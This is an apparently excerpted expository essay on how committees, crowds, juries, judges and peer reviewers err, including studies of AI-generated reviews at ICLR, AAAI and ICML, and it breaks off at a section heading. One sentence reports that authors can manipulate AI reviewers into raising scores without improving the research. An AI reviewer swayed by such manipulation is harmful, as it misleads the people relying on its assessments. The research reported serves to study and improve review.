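The programmers couldn't copy each other, but committee members hear what their colleagues think. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, measured how this affects simple estimates. They divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006 (198). The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for close answers. Depending on the question, they saw nothing between rounds, the group's average, or everyone's answers.

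Students who saw other answers moved towards them and became more confident. The spread of answers narrowed sharply, but the group's error hardly changed. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, where someone seeking advice would be less likely to look for it.

Some of that confidence was justified. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, if a group's members disagree less and the group's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate. Each student was therefore right to look at the others' answers, much as each of the nine members in the earlier example was right to copy the adviser. But an outsider who consulted the whole group got no more accurate an answer, and the closer agreement made that answer look more reliable than it was.

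In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the centralised ones one person was connected to everyone else. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that group estimates, for example of the calories in food, improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

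When people have equal influence on each other, their average estimate improves because accurate people tend to revise their answers less. If everyone moved towards the average by the same proportion, it would stay the same. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 150, which average 120. If the first moves only to 93, the second stays at 120 and the third comes down to 135, the new average is 116. In a centralised network, everyone instead drifts towards one person, who may be well or badly informed.

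Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reconciled much of the conflict by reanalysing four experiments, including these two, with 2,885 participants in total. How well a group does depends on its first guesses as well as its network. When the guesses are spread fairly evenly around a centre, groups do better if everyone has equal influence. When a few guesses are far too high, groups do better with concentrated influence, because those guesses distort an equal average and a randomly placed leader is unlikely to have made one of them. The Zurich students' first answers to the murder question averaged 838, but their median was 170, and a group that used the median would have much less need of a leader.

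Many experiments have found that opinions narrow, but Lorenz and colleagues' failure to find improvement does not hold generally. They saw a slight improvement themselves, and 24 group trials in each condition could easily have been too few to detect a modest one. Predicting whether discussion will help a committee estimate something requires knowing who has influence in it and how its members are likely to err at the start.

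### Juries and the size of a punishment

Researchers can measure whether discussion changes the punishment people choose for a company, even though they can't look up the right punishment. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports an experiment with more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 people eligible for jury service. Jurors considered a case in which a company had injured someone, privately recorded the punitive damages they would award, and then deliberated in groups of six.

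The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount the median juror had wanted before the discussion, so juries were not simply averaging their members' views or adopting the middle one. In 27 per cent of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had written down beforehand. Schkade and colleagues call this upward shift the severity shift. They attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, meaning that once a group has agreed to punish a company, it is easier to argue for a larger sum than for a smaller one.

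Jurors also rated how much punishment the company deserved on a scale from 0 to 8. Discussion pushed each jury's rating further in the direction its members already favoured, whether mild or harsh. The later book *Punitive Damages*, which covers more than 600 mock juries, adds that people largely agreed about how badly a defendant had behaved but were erratic in turning this judgement into dollars. Juries may therefore be more consistent when they use a scale they understand than when they can award any sum.

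Exxon paid for part of this research while fighting a multibillion-dollar punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the research because of that funding. Random error is unlikely to explain such a consistent upward shift. But without a correct award for comparison, the experiments can't show that the juries became less just, only that six people agreed on a sum that most of them would have rejected before deliberating.

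### Discussion strengthens a shared leaning

The shift in the punishment ratings is an example of group polarization, in which discussion pushes members further in the direction they already favoured. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that French students liked President de Gaulle more, and Americans less, after discussing them. A year later, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students into groups by their racial attitudes. Discussing racial issues made the more prejudiced groups more prejudiced and the less prejudiced groups less prejudiced.

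This is probably the most informative experiment of its kind on value failures. The same procedure made one group's values worse and another's better, much as majority voting in Condorcet's theorem magnifies voters' competence or incompetence. After discussion, a committee of mildly vindictive people is likely to choose something harsher than its members would alone.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for two causes of polarization. Members mostly hear arguments for the side most of them already favour, and they want to appear at least as committed to it as their colleagues. Isenberg put the average correlations at about 0.75 for the first cause and 0.44 for the second, both large for social psychology. Polarization also appeared outside universities. In 2005 Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty Colorado citizens discuss climate change, affirmative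 action and same-sex civil unions with people from their own town. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, groups from Colorado Springs became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

Discussion does not always polarize groups. In Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organisers recruit a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, and put a trained moderator in each small group. In 2022 Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues examined about 2,600 combinations of group and issue from 21 of these events and found no regular tendency to polarize. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because the sampling mixed the groups and the briefings supplied arguments that a like-minded group would have lacked. Most real committees resemble the Colorado groups more than Fishkin's, because people appoint colleagues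 who think as they do.

### Judging alone before talking

One simple remedy is to have members write down their judgements before anyone speaks. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, extends this over several rounds. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator circulates a summary of the answers, often with the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers without meeting. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi did better than a simple average of separate opinions in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. The studies were small and ran the method in different ways, so the tallies support Delphi but don't show how large its advantage is.

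Keeping several groups apart can work better still. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires answer general-knowledge questions alone and then discuss some of them in groups of five. Averaging the agreed answers of four groups was more accurate than averaging the whole crowd's original guesses. Discussion removed absurd answers within each group, and separation stopped one group's mistakes from spreading to the others. A large organisation could copy this fairly easily by giving an important question to several small panels that don't confer with each other.

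### Dissenters, assigned and real

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor told the truth, they gave wrong answers only about a quarter as often. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland and reported similar results in 2023. People conformed on 33 per cent of trials, or 25 per cent if they were paid for correct answers. The effect extended to opinions, with people conforming 38 per cent of the time when political statements replaced the lines.

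If a single dissenter helps so much, a committee might appoint one. The traditional model is the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared people playing this role with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters prompted the rest of the group to think of more original ideas. The appointed advocates made similar arguments, but members often responded by thinking of more reasons for their own position. Nemeth suggests that people take an argument more seriously when the speaker risks something by making it.

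Nemeth counted people's thoughts and proposals, which doesn't show that their decisions were better. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues came closer to studying decisions in 2002, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. The groups had to choose between two options and could request more articles about them. Groups that agreed from the start mostly asked for articles supporting their preference. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, but a member who really preferred the other option reduced it more.

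### What only one member knows

Groups also tend to neglect information that only one member holds. Suppose a committee of four is choosing between two candidates, Jones and Smith. All four members know the same three strengths of Jones. Smith has four comparable strengths, but each member knows of a different one. Each member therefore prefers Jones, although their combined information shows that Smith is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

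Garold Stasser and William Titus devised a test of group decisions in 1985, using an imaginary student election. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the information was scattered among members, an arrangement called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew, since any of the four could mention it. The result is one of the best-replicated findings about committees. A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies and more than 3,000 groups, and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

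It also complicates the advice to judge first and talk later. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that groups whose members learned each other's preferences at the outset paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse choices. A chair who collects private judgements should therefore keep them sealed, and ask what each person knows before asking whom they would choose. In another of Schulz-Hardt's experiments, groups were more likely to find the best candidate when their members began with different preferences, even if all of those preferences were wrong.

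### Power and careers

In nearly all these experiments, members' interests matched the group's. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out competition, group pressure and authority, and paid students only for being accurate. In government, by contrast, an official who correctly contradicts a minister may lose a promotion. Experimenters have simulated such conflicts of interest on a small scale. Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera found in 2009 that people working on a hidden profile withheld more of their private information when they were competing with the other members. Self-interest can also make people follow the majority, according to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*. The stakes in such studies are a small payment or brief pride, and nobody knows how much the effects would grow if members' livelihoods depended on the outcome.

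Real stakes could also improve a committee's decisions. Mock jurors know that no company will pay what they award, and they may be less careful than people who have to live with the result. Unlike the strangers who meet once in a laboratory group, members of a long-running committee can learn whose judgement to trust, and they have staff who can look for missing evidence.

Experimenters also choose who sits in a group and what it discusses, usually at random or to suit the test. In a government or a company, the person whose judgement most needs checking often makes those choices. A leader can leave a likely dissenter off the committee, or withhold a document that would have changed its decision. Experiments can measure what happens after a dissenter speaks, but not how often institutions include one.

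## Field tests of peer review, with and without AI reviewers

Scientific journals and conferences run thousands of small committees that judge real work, with authors' careers at stake, so researchers can study them without inventing a task. Before accepting a paper, an editor or conference chair sends it to a few specialists, who are usually anonymous and unpaid. These reviewers look for mistakes in the methods, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and work that is sound but unimportant.

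Most of these failings concern facts and reasoning. Reviewers can also catch failures of value, such as an experiment that harms people or a result slanted to please a sponsor, but they often depend on the author to disclose them. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, most reviewers in a survey said they read a paper more carefully if its author disclosed a financial tie to the maker of the drug in the study, so an author who hides the tie avoids the extra scrutiny.

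### The same papers, two committees

As chairs of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, Cortes and Lawrence ran an experiment in 2014 that they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge about a tenth of the submissions independently. The committees made these decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

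| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9 per cent. Each accepted only about half the papers the other accepted, so rerunning the process would have changed roughly half the conference programme.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions. The reviewers didn't know which papers were in the experiment, so they had no reason to take unusual care. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. If they had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent. Again, when one committee accepted a paper, the other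 rejected it about half the time (50.6 per cent). The overall disagreement rate is lower because both committees rejected most papers.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent without the cases where the senior researcher in charge had noted that the decision could go the other way. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. They agreed even less on which papers were the very best. One committee picked 29 for special prominence and the other 25, with only three in common.

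The 2021 experiment also provided a rare measure of how consistently reviewers notice ethical problems. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, but whether a troubling paper was flagged still depended heavily on who reviewed it.

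To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into three parts: one shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, one reflecting how generous the reviewer usually was, and one reflecting that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After removing generosity, they found that the shared and personal parts each accounted for about half of the variation. Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part objective, but they can infer from their model only that reviewers share it. If every reviewer overrates papers with difficult mathematics, the shared part will include that bias too.

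Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the papers had seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to other outlets, those with better scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not strong ones. This may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also partly reflect attention, which a paper can attract by being wrong.

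### Errors planted on purpose

Medical journals have tested reviewers more directly by adding errors to a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues put eight errors into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The 221 who replied noticed about two on average. *The Peer Review Process*, a later review of the subject, notes that nobody found more than five. Neither concealing the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed how many errors reviewers found.

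*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers, some of whom received training. The researchers used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. Training had only a small effect. In another study, 68 per cent of reviewers of an invented manuscript failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

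These counts probably understate how many errors reviewers can find, because one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, and a busy reviewer who has found it has little reason to list eight more. Still, a single reviewer will usually miss any particular mistake.

### Noise and independence

Several reviewers can catch many more errors than one, provided that they miss different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of finding any given error, which is about the rate for the first of Schroter's papers. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.71³, or 64 per cent, so together they will find nearly six of the nine major errors on average. Three reviewers who always notice the same things will find fewer than three errors on average. Real reviewers fall between these two cases, because some errors are hard for everyone to find, just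 as some inputs were hard for all the programmers in the software experiments.

The reviewers who together catch the most problems will therefore submit reports that look inconsistent. The two NeurIPS committees, for example, raised ethics flags on few of the same papers. This made the flags unreliable for any one paper, but together the committees flagged 42 papers, almost twice as many as either did alone. It is not known how many of those flags were justified.

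Disagreement is not valuable in itself, though. Two committees that decided by independent lotteries would disagree more than the NeurIPS committees did, but they would be useless. Agreement doesn't guarantee competence either, since, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees would agree perfectly if they both selected papers by the number of references. They suggest that, because some errors are inevitable, varied errors may be better, as they don't always hurt the same kind of paper.

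Independence between conferences matters because authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. If a good but unconventional paper has an even chance at each of three conferences, its chance of getting into at least one is 87.5 per cent. If all three rely on a reviewer with the same prejudice against it, the second and third attempts don't improve its chances. Independence also helps bad papers. One with a 15 per cent chance at each conference has a 39 per cent chance of getting into at least one of the three.

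### AI reviewers at ICLR 2026

Much of the best evidence on AI reviewing comes from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which let reviewers use AI in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed all 75,800 reviews. Detection software had classed 21 per cent of them as fully AI-generated. To check the software, they found 58 reviews that authors had publicly accused of being AI-written, and it had flagged 50 of them.

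Baumann and colleagues also had two AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 60 of the papers. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the AI scores, about the same as their correlation of 0.14 with each other on the same papers.

The 0.49 correlation between the two AI models is more worrying, although two excellent reviewers would also agree with each other. If AI and human reviewers were measuring the same quality and differed only in how much random error they added, their scores would correlate at about √(0.49 × 0.14), or 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.15, so the two models seem to have shared some preferences that the human reviewers lacked. With only 60 papers, this evidence is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show whose preferences were better.

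Baumann and colleagues then measured how well scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted, using AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

On 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. Part of this gap arose because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were closer, at 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores. Combining human and AI scores gave an AUC of 0.884 on the full set of 8,015 papers, higher than either alone.

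A review score can predict acceptance without being right about the paper, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and could have been influenced by them. If they recognised AI-generated reviews and discounted them, the AI scores would predict acceptance badly even if those scores were right about the papers. Some reviewers may also have chosen the score themselves and had an AI write only the text. And if ICLR's decisions were as inconsistent as those at NeurIPS, acceptance was partly luck.

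The text of the reviews is weaker evidence of uniformity than Baumann and colleagues' phrase "hivemind effect" suggests. They found that, among real reviews, AI-generated reviews of different papers were 0.29 standard deviations more similar to each other than other reviews were. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a random pair of AI-generated reviews would be more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Comparing only reviews of similar length roughly halves the effect.

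In the simulation with 60 papers, the difference was between 1.4 and 3.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 84 per cent of the time or more. But each model reviewed every paper with one fixed prompt. Claude used "how does the method handle" in its reviews of more than a fifth of the papers, whereas no stock phrase appeared in even 1 per cent of a sample of the real AI-generated reviews. Reviewers who use different models and instructions evidently get more varied text. The simulation may be a better guide to what would happen if a conference used one official AI reviewer for everybody. Neither comparison measures opinions directly, since two reviews can use similar language to make different criticisms.

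Results also depend on the model. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models score 50 ICLR submissions. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, while those of two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, did not correlate significantly with it. GPT-5's result is higher than the figures from Baumann and colleagues partly because it was compared with an average, which is less noisy than a single reviewer's score. All three models were far too generous, with average scores of 6.8 out of 10 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from the other two, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so the size of these errors may already be out of date.

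Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI should not write reviews. They argue that human biases differ from reviewer to reviewer and partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data tend to share the same biases. They also show that authors can manipulate AI reviewers into giving higher scores without improving the research.

### AI as an extra reviewer

The case for AI reviewers is stronger when they add to human reviewers without replacing any. AAAI, a general conference on AI, tried this for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review, costing less than a dollar. These reviews contained no score or recommendation. The system examined each paper in several stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for earlier work and then criticised its own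 draft.

In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, which were dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

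The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from an AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI reviews had no scores and so could not directly lower a paper's average. Committee members' answers still suggest that AI and human reviewers miss different things. About 47 per cent agreed that the AI had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and about 49 per cent agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their view of the paper.

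Biswas and colleagues also ran a modern version of the medical journals' test. They had an AI plant 783 errors in published papers, and their system caught 64 per cent of them, against 43 per cent for a model given a single instruction to review the paper. These results are not directly comparable with the *BMJ* reviewers' 29 per cent, because the papers and errors were quite different and no human reviewers took the newer test. The test also did not penalise false alarms.

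In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a similar test by planting 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers. They argue that researchers should judge AI reviewers by the errors they catch, not by how closely they imitate people. This seems right, since a perfect imitation would also miss what people miss. However, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Human raters who examined 50 of the contradictions thought about a third did not fit smoothly with the surrounding text.

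If a conference wanted several AI reviewers per paper, the overlap between the errors they missed would matter as much as the detection rate. Planted errors work well for measuring this overlap because the experimenter knows what each reviewer should have found.

AI can also give reviewers feedback. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system read newly submitted reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as explaining a vague complaint or rephrasing a rude one. It did not propose new criticisms of the paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers revised 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4 per cent in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases.

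The suggestions did not significantly change average scores or acceptance rates. This is some evidence that one AI adviser, working on nearly 19,000 reviews, did not push decisions in a single direction. Reviewers could still have become more alike, because scores can move closer together while their average stays the same. The suggestions seem to have improved how reviewers expressed their judgements more than the judgements themselves.

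NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* for 2026 could test the effect on judgement more directly. It compares reviewers who work without AI, reviewers who can use it freely and reviewers who receive structured guidance. Senior researchers then assess the reviews without knowing which group produced them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a comparison of the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews at EMNLP, a conference on language technology.

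### Rules for reviewers, and who keeps them

Fichtl and colleagues also surveyed the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 111 conferences and journals in May 2026. Of the 63 AI conferences, 51 per cent allowed some use and 21 per cent prohibited it. Of the 48 medical journals, 58 per cent prohibited it. Most of the medical journals that allowed some use still forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript, which authors submit in confidence.

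ICML, a large machine-learning conference, adopted two policies on reviewers' use of AI for 2026. Policy A banned it, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B allowed reviewers to use AI to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to ask about strengths and weaknesses or to write the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that past reviewers were divided when surveyed. About 40 per cent strongly preferred a ban and 30 per cent strongly preferred the permissive rule, though only 74 people replied.

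Policy B is meant to keep the judgement human, but a reviewer's judgement depends on what she thinks the paper says. If several reviewers ask the same AI to explain a difficult proof and it misreads the proof, they may all make the same criticism in their own words. The organisers excluded AI summaries from Policy B to preserve human assessment, but they allowed explanations of background and concepts, which carry some of the same risk.

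To enforce Policy A, the organisers put a hidden watermark in each submitted file that could leave a trace in an AI-written review. A person then checked every flagged review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers broke the rule in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of all reviews at the conference. For each submission, ICML requires the authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and it rejected 497 papers whose nominated reviewer had broken the rule.

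The true number of violations was probably higher. Reviewers could easily get round the watermark, which mainly caught people who gave an AI the whole file and copied its answer. The 1 per cent is also a share of a total that includes Policy B reviews, so the rate among reviewers who had agreed to the ban must have been higher. An overcount from false accusations is much less likely, since the organisers put the chance of even one at 1 in 10,000.

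Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had been assigned to Policy A, the ban. The offenders had either chosen the ban or said they would accept it, so most of them probably knew the rule and broke it anyway. Knowingly breaking the rule is a failure of value, even if the AI's reviews were accurate. These violations also mean that an editor who receives three reports under a ban cannot assume that three people wrote them.

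## Court records: juries, mixed panels and appeals

A conference can send the same paper to two committees, but courts don't try a defendant twice to see whether a second jury agrees. They do assign many jurors and judges more or less by chance. If a county summons potential jurors at random, defendants who face different sorts of jury should on average be equally guilty and equally well defended, so a consistent difference in verdicts probably comes from the jurors.

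Court records provide weaker evidence than an experiment. Assignment is random only within one court at one time, so a researcher who pools many courts may mistake a difference between places for a difference between judges. Lawyers reject some jurors, and defendants who dislike their chances may plead guilty, so the juries and cases that reach a verdict are not fully random. Neither a difference in verdicts nor a reversal on appeal shows who was right.

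### Potential jurors in Florida

In 2012 the economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson published a study of more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. They compared jury pools instead of final juries because chance largely determines who is in the pool, whereas lawyers choose jurors from it with the case in mind. Few residents were Black, so about 40 per cent of the pools had no Black members.

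| | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black member in the pool | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Most of the pools in the second row had only one or two Black members, so a single potential juror seems to have made a large difference. Juries from these pools convicted more white defendants, so the effect was not simply greater leniency.

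Equal conviction rates don't prove that the verdicts were fair, because guilt may have been more common in one group of defendants than in the other. But the Black defendants in the two rows should have been equally likely to be guilty, since chance decided which pool they faced. If so, about one in ten would have been convicted by one kind of jury and not by the other, and one of those outcomes must be wrong. The two error rates for Black defendants must then add up to at least ten percentage points, however the errors are split between the two kinds of jury.

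A Black juror might raise a doubt that nobody else would, or white jurors might take more care when a Black juror is present. A potential juror who never joins the jury can also affect it, because a lawyer who uses a challenge to remove that person has one fewer to use on others. All of these explanations could be true without the white jurors becoming less prejudiced. The sample was fairly small, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller than the estimate, but the trials were real, whereas the mock juries awarded damages that nobody would pay.

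### How much judges differ

Judges who sit alone often decide similar cases very differently from colleagues in the same building, and these differences provide a measure of individual error. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 5 per cent. Chance differences in the strength of the cases each judge received could hardly explain so wide a gap.

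A panel of three would reduce this lottery only if most judges agreed about a claim. If 70 per cent of a court's judges would grant it, a panel would lower the chance of a refusal from 30 to about 22 per cent, by Condorcet's arithmetic. If the judges are evenly split, the chance is 50 per cent with either one judge or three.

Averaging works better for prison sentences, which are numbers. In 1981 researchers asked 208 American federal judges to sentence the same 16 imaginary offenders. According to *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, the average prison term was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.8 years on average for the same offender. If three judges each wrote down a sentence and the court imposed the average, the average difference between two such panels would fall to about 2.2 years. Averaging would not remove any harshness that all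 the judges shared.

Congress tried to make sentences more consistent through rules rather than panels, and federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith later estimated that the gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17 per cent to 11 per cent. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because two judges can have the same average even if one is harder on drug dealers and the other on fraudsters. Because every judge follows the same guidelines, a guideline that is too severe makes all the judges too severe.

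### One colleague from the other party

The US federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges, assigned more or less at random. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions in 13 areas of law. They used the party of the appointing president as a rough guide to each judge's politics. They then counted how often panels reached the stereotypically liberal result, such as a ruling for a worker who alleged sex discrimination or against a company that challenged an environmental regulation.

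| Liberal rulings, by number of Democratic appointees | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 areas | 34% | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| Sex discrimination | 31% | 38% | 49% | 75% |
| Environmental regulation | 27% | 55% | 62% | 72% |
| Criminal appeals | 31% | 31% | 40% | 34% |

On three-judge panels, the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote about as well as the judge's own party did. Two judges of the same party can outvote the third, so a lone colleague from the other party should make no difference if everyone simply votes their own view. In the areas where party mattered, Democratic appointees voted liberally 63 per cent of the time when both colleagues were also Democratic appointees, and 51 per cent when one was a Republican appointee. Republican appointees moved less, from 30 per cent on all-Republican panels to 35 per cent with one Democratic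 appointee present. Party hardly predicted votes at all in criminal appeals, property rights and federalism.

Sunstein and colleagues consider several explanations. The lone judge may persuade the others, or trade a vote for a more moderate opinion. A judge who expects to lose may also go along because dissenting takes work and annoys colleagues. This would not explain why the majority also yields. The majority may fear a whistleblower, a colleague who could publish a dissent showing that they had ignored the law. Panels with members from only one party may also polarize, as like-minded discussion groups do.

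Only some of these would count as correcting a bias. If the majority was about to ignore a precedent and the threat of a dissent stopped it, the panel worked as a cross-check, though it constrained the judges without changing their values. If the judges bargained their way to the middle, the result is an improvement only if the middle is nearer the right answer. We can't tell these cases apart from the voting records. But on abortion and the death penalty, where judges probably hold their firmest convictions, colleagues had no visible effect on individual votes. This suggests that some of the yielding on other issues is courtesy, which judges give up when an issue matters enough to them.

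A colleague's sex can have a similar effect. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010), in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, matched similar cases in 13 areas of law and found consistent differences between male and female judges only in sex discrimination, where men were about 10 percentage points less likely to rule for the person alleging it. Men were significantly more likely to rule for that person if a woman sat with them. Boyd and colleagues think this fits an informational account, in which women know something relevant that their colleagues don't. That account explains why the difference is confined to one area. The pattern is weaker evidence about why the men changed their votes, because men who only wanted to avoid a dissent would also change them only where women voted differently.

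These estimates depend on which cases researchers compare. A court with more women has more mixed panels but may also be in a more liberal part of the country. Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, reanalysed the same sex-discrimination cases and argued that researchers benefit from random assignment only if they restrict their comparisons to exploit it.

Two other studies raise doubts about whether persuasion on panels corrects errors. Miller and Curry, in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who sit with a specialist in the relevant area of law tend to vote in line with the specialist's ideology, so expertise can spread a bias as well as correct one. Hu, in *Broadening Diversity on the Bench*, found that being female or Black had no significant effect on a judge's own votes, but having such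 a judge on the panel made a liberal decision more likely. The other judges may have behaved differently in that colleague's presence without hearing any new argument. However, most panels are unanimous, which makes it hard to tell one member's leanings from another's.

A better test of whether judges change their minds is whether the influence continues after the panel ends. Marco Battaglini, Jorgen Harris and Eleonora Patacchini found that judges randomly assigned to sit with more women were later more likely to hire women as law clerks. This is some evidence of a lasting change, although it concerns hiring rather than how judges decide cases.

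### Appeals by innocent people

Someone convicted in an American state court can usually seek review three times: through a direct appeal, a further state proceeding, and a federal habeas corpus petition, in which a federal court decides whether the imprisonment is lawful. Each later review helps an innocent prisoner only if it catches errors that the earlier ones missed.

DNA testing made it possible to check court decisions against the truth. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined the cases of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after being convicted of rape or murder. Courts had issued written decisions during the appeals in 133 of these cases. Garrett compared the 121 that did not involve a death sentence with 121 randomly chosen cases from the same states and years, with the same charges but no DNA test. Courts had reversed 11 of the innocent people's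 convictions (9 per cent) and 12 of the others (10 per cent).

On these figures, an innocent prisoner had no better chance on appeal than a typical one. The closer scrutiny in death-penalty cases doesn't seem to have helped judges identify the innocent either. Of the 12 innocent people sentenced to death whose cases had written decisions, 7 (58 per cent) had their convictions reversed. An earlier study had found that courts overturned 68 per cent of all death-penalty judgments.

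The comparison probably makes the courts look worse than they were. Innocent people freed for good on appeal didn't need a DNA test, so Garrett could study only those the courts had failed. Some of the 121 comparison prisoners may also have been innocent, and with groups this small the study could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Judges did sometimes sense that something was wrong, and in 8 of the 18 reversals, including the death-penalty cases, a court remarked on how weak the prosecution's evidence was.

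### Why a second court repeats the first one's mistake

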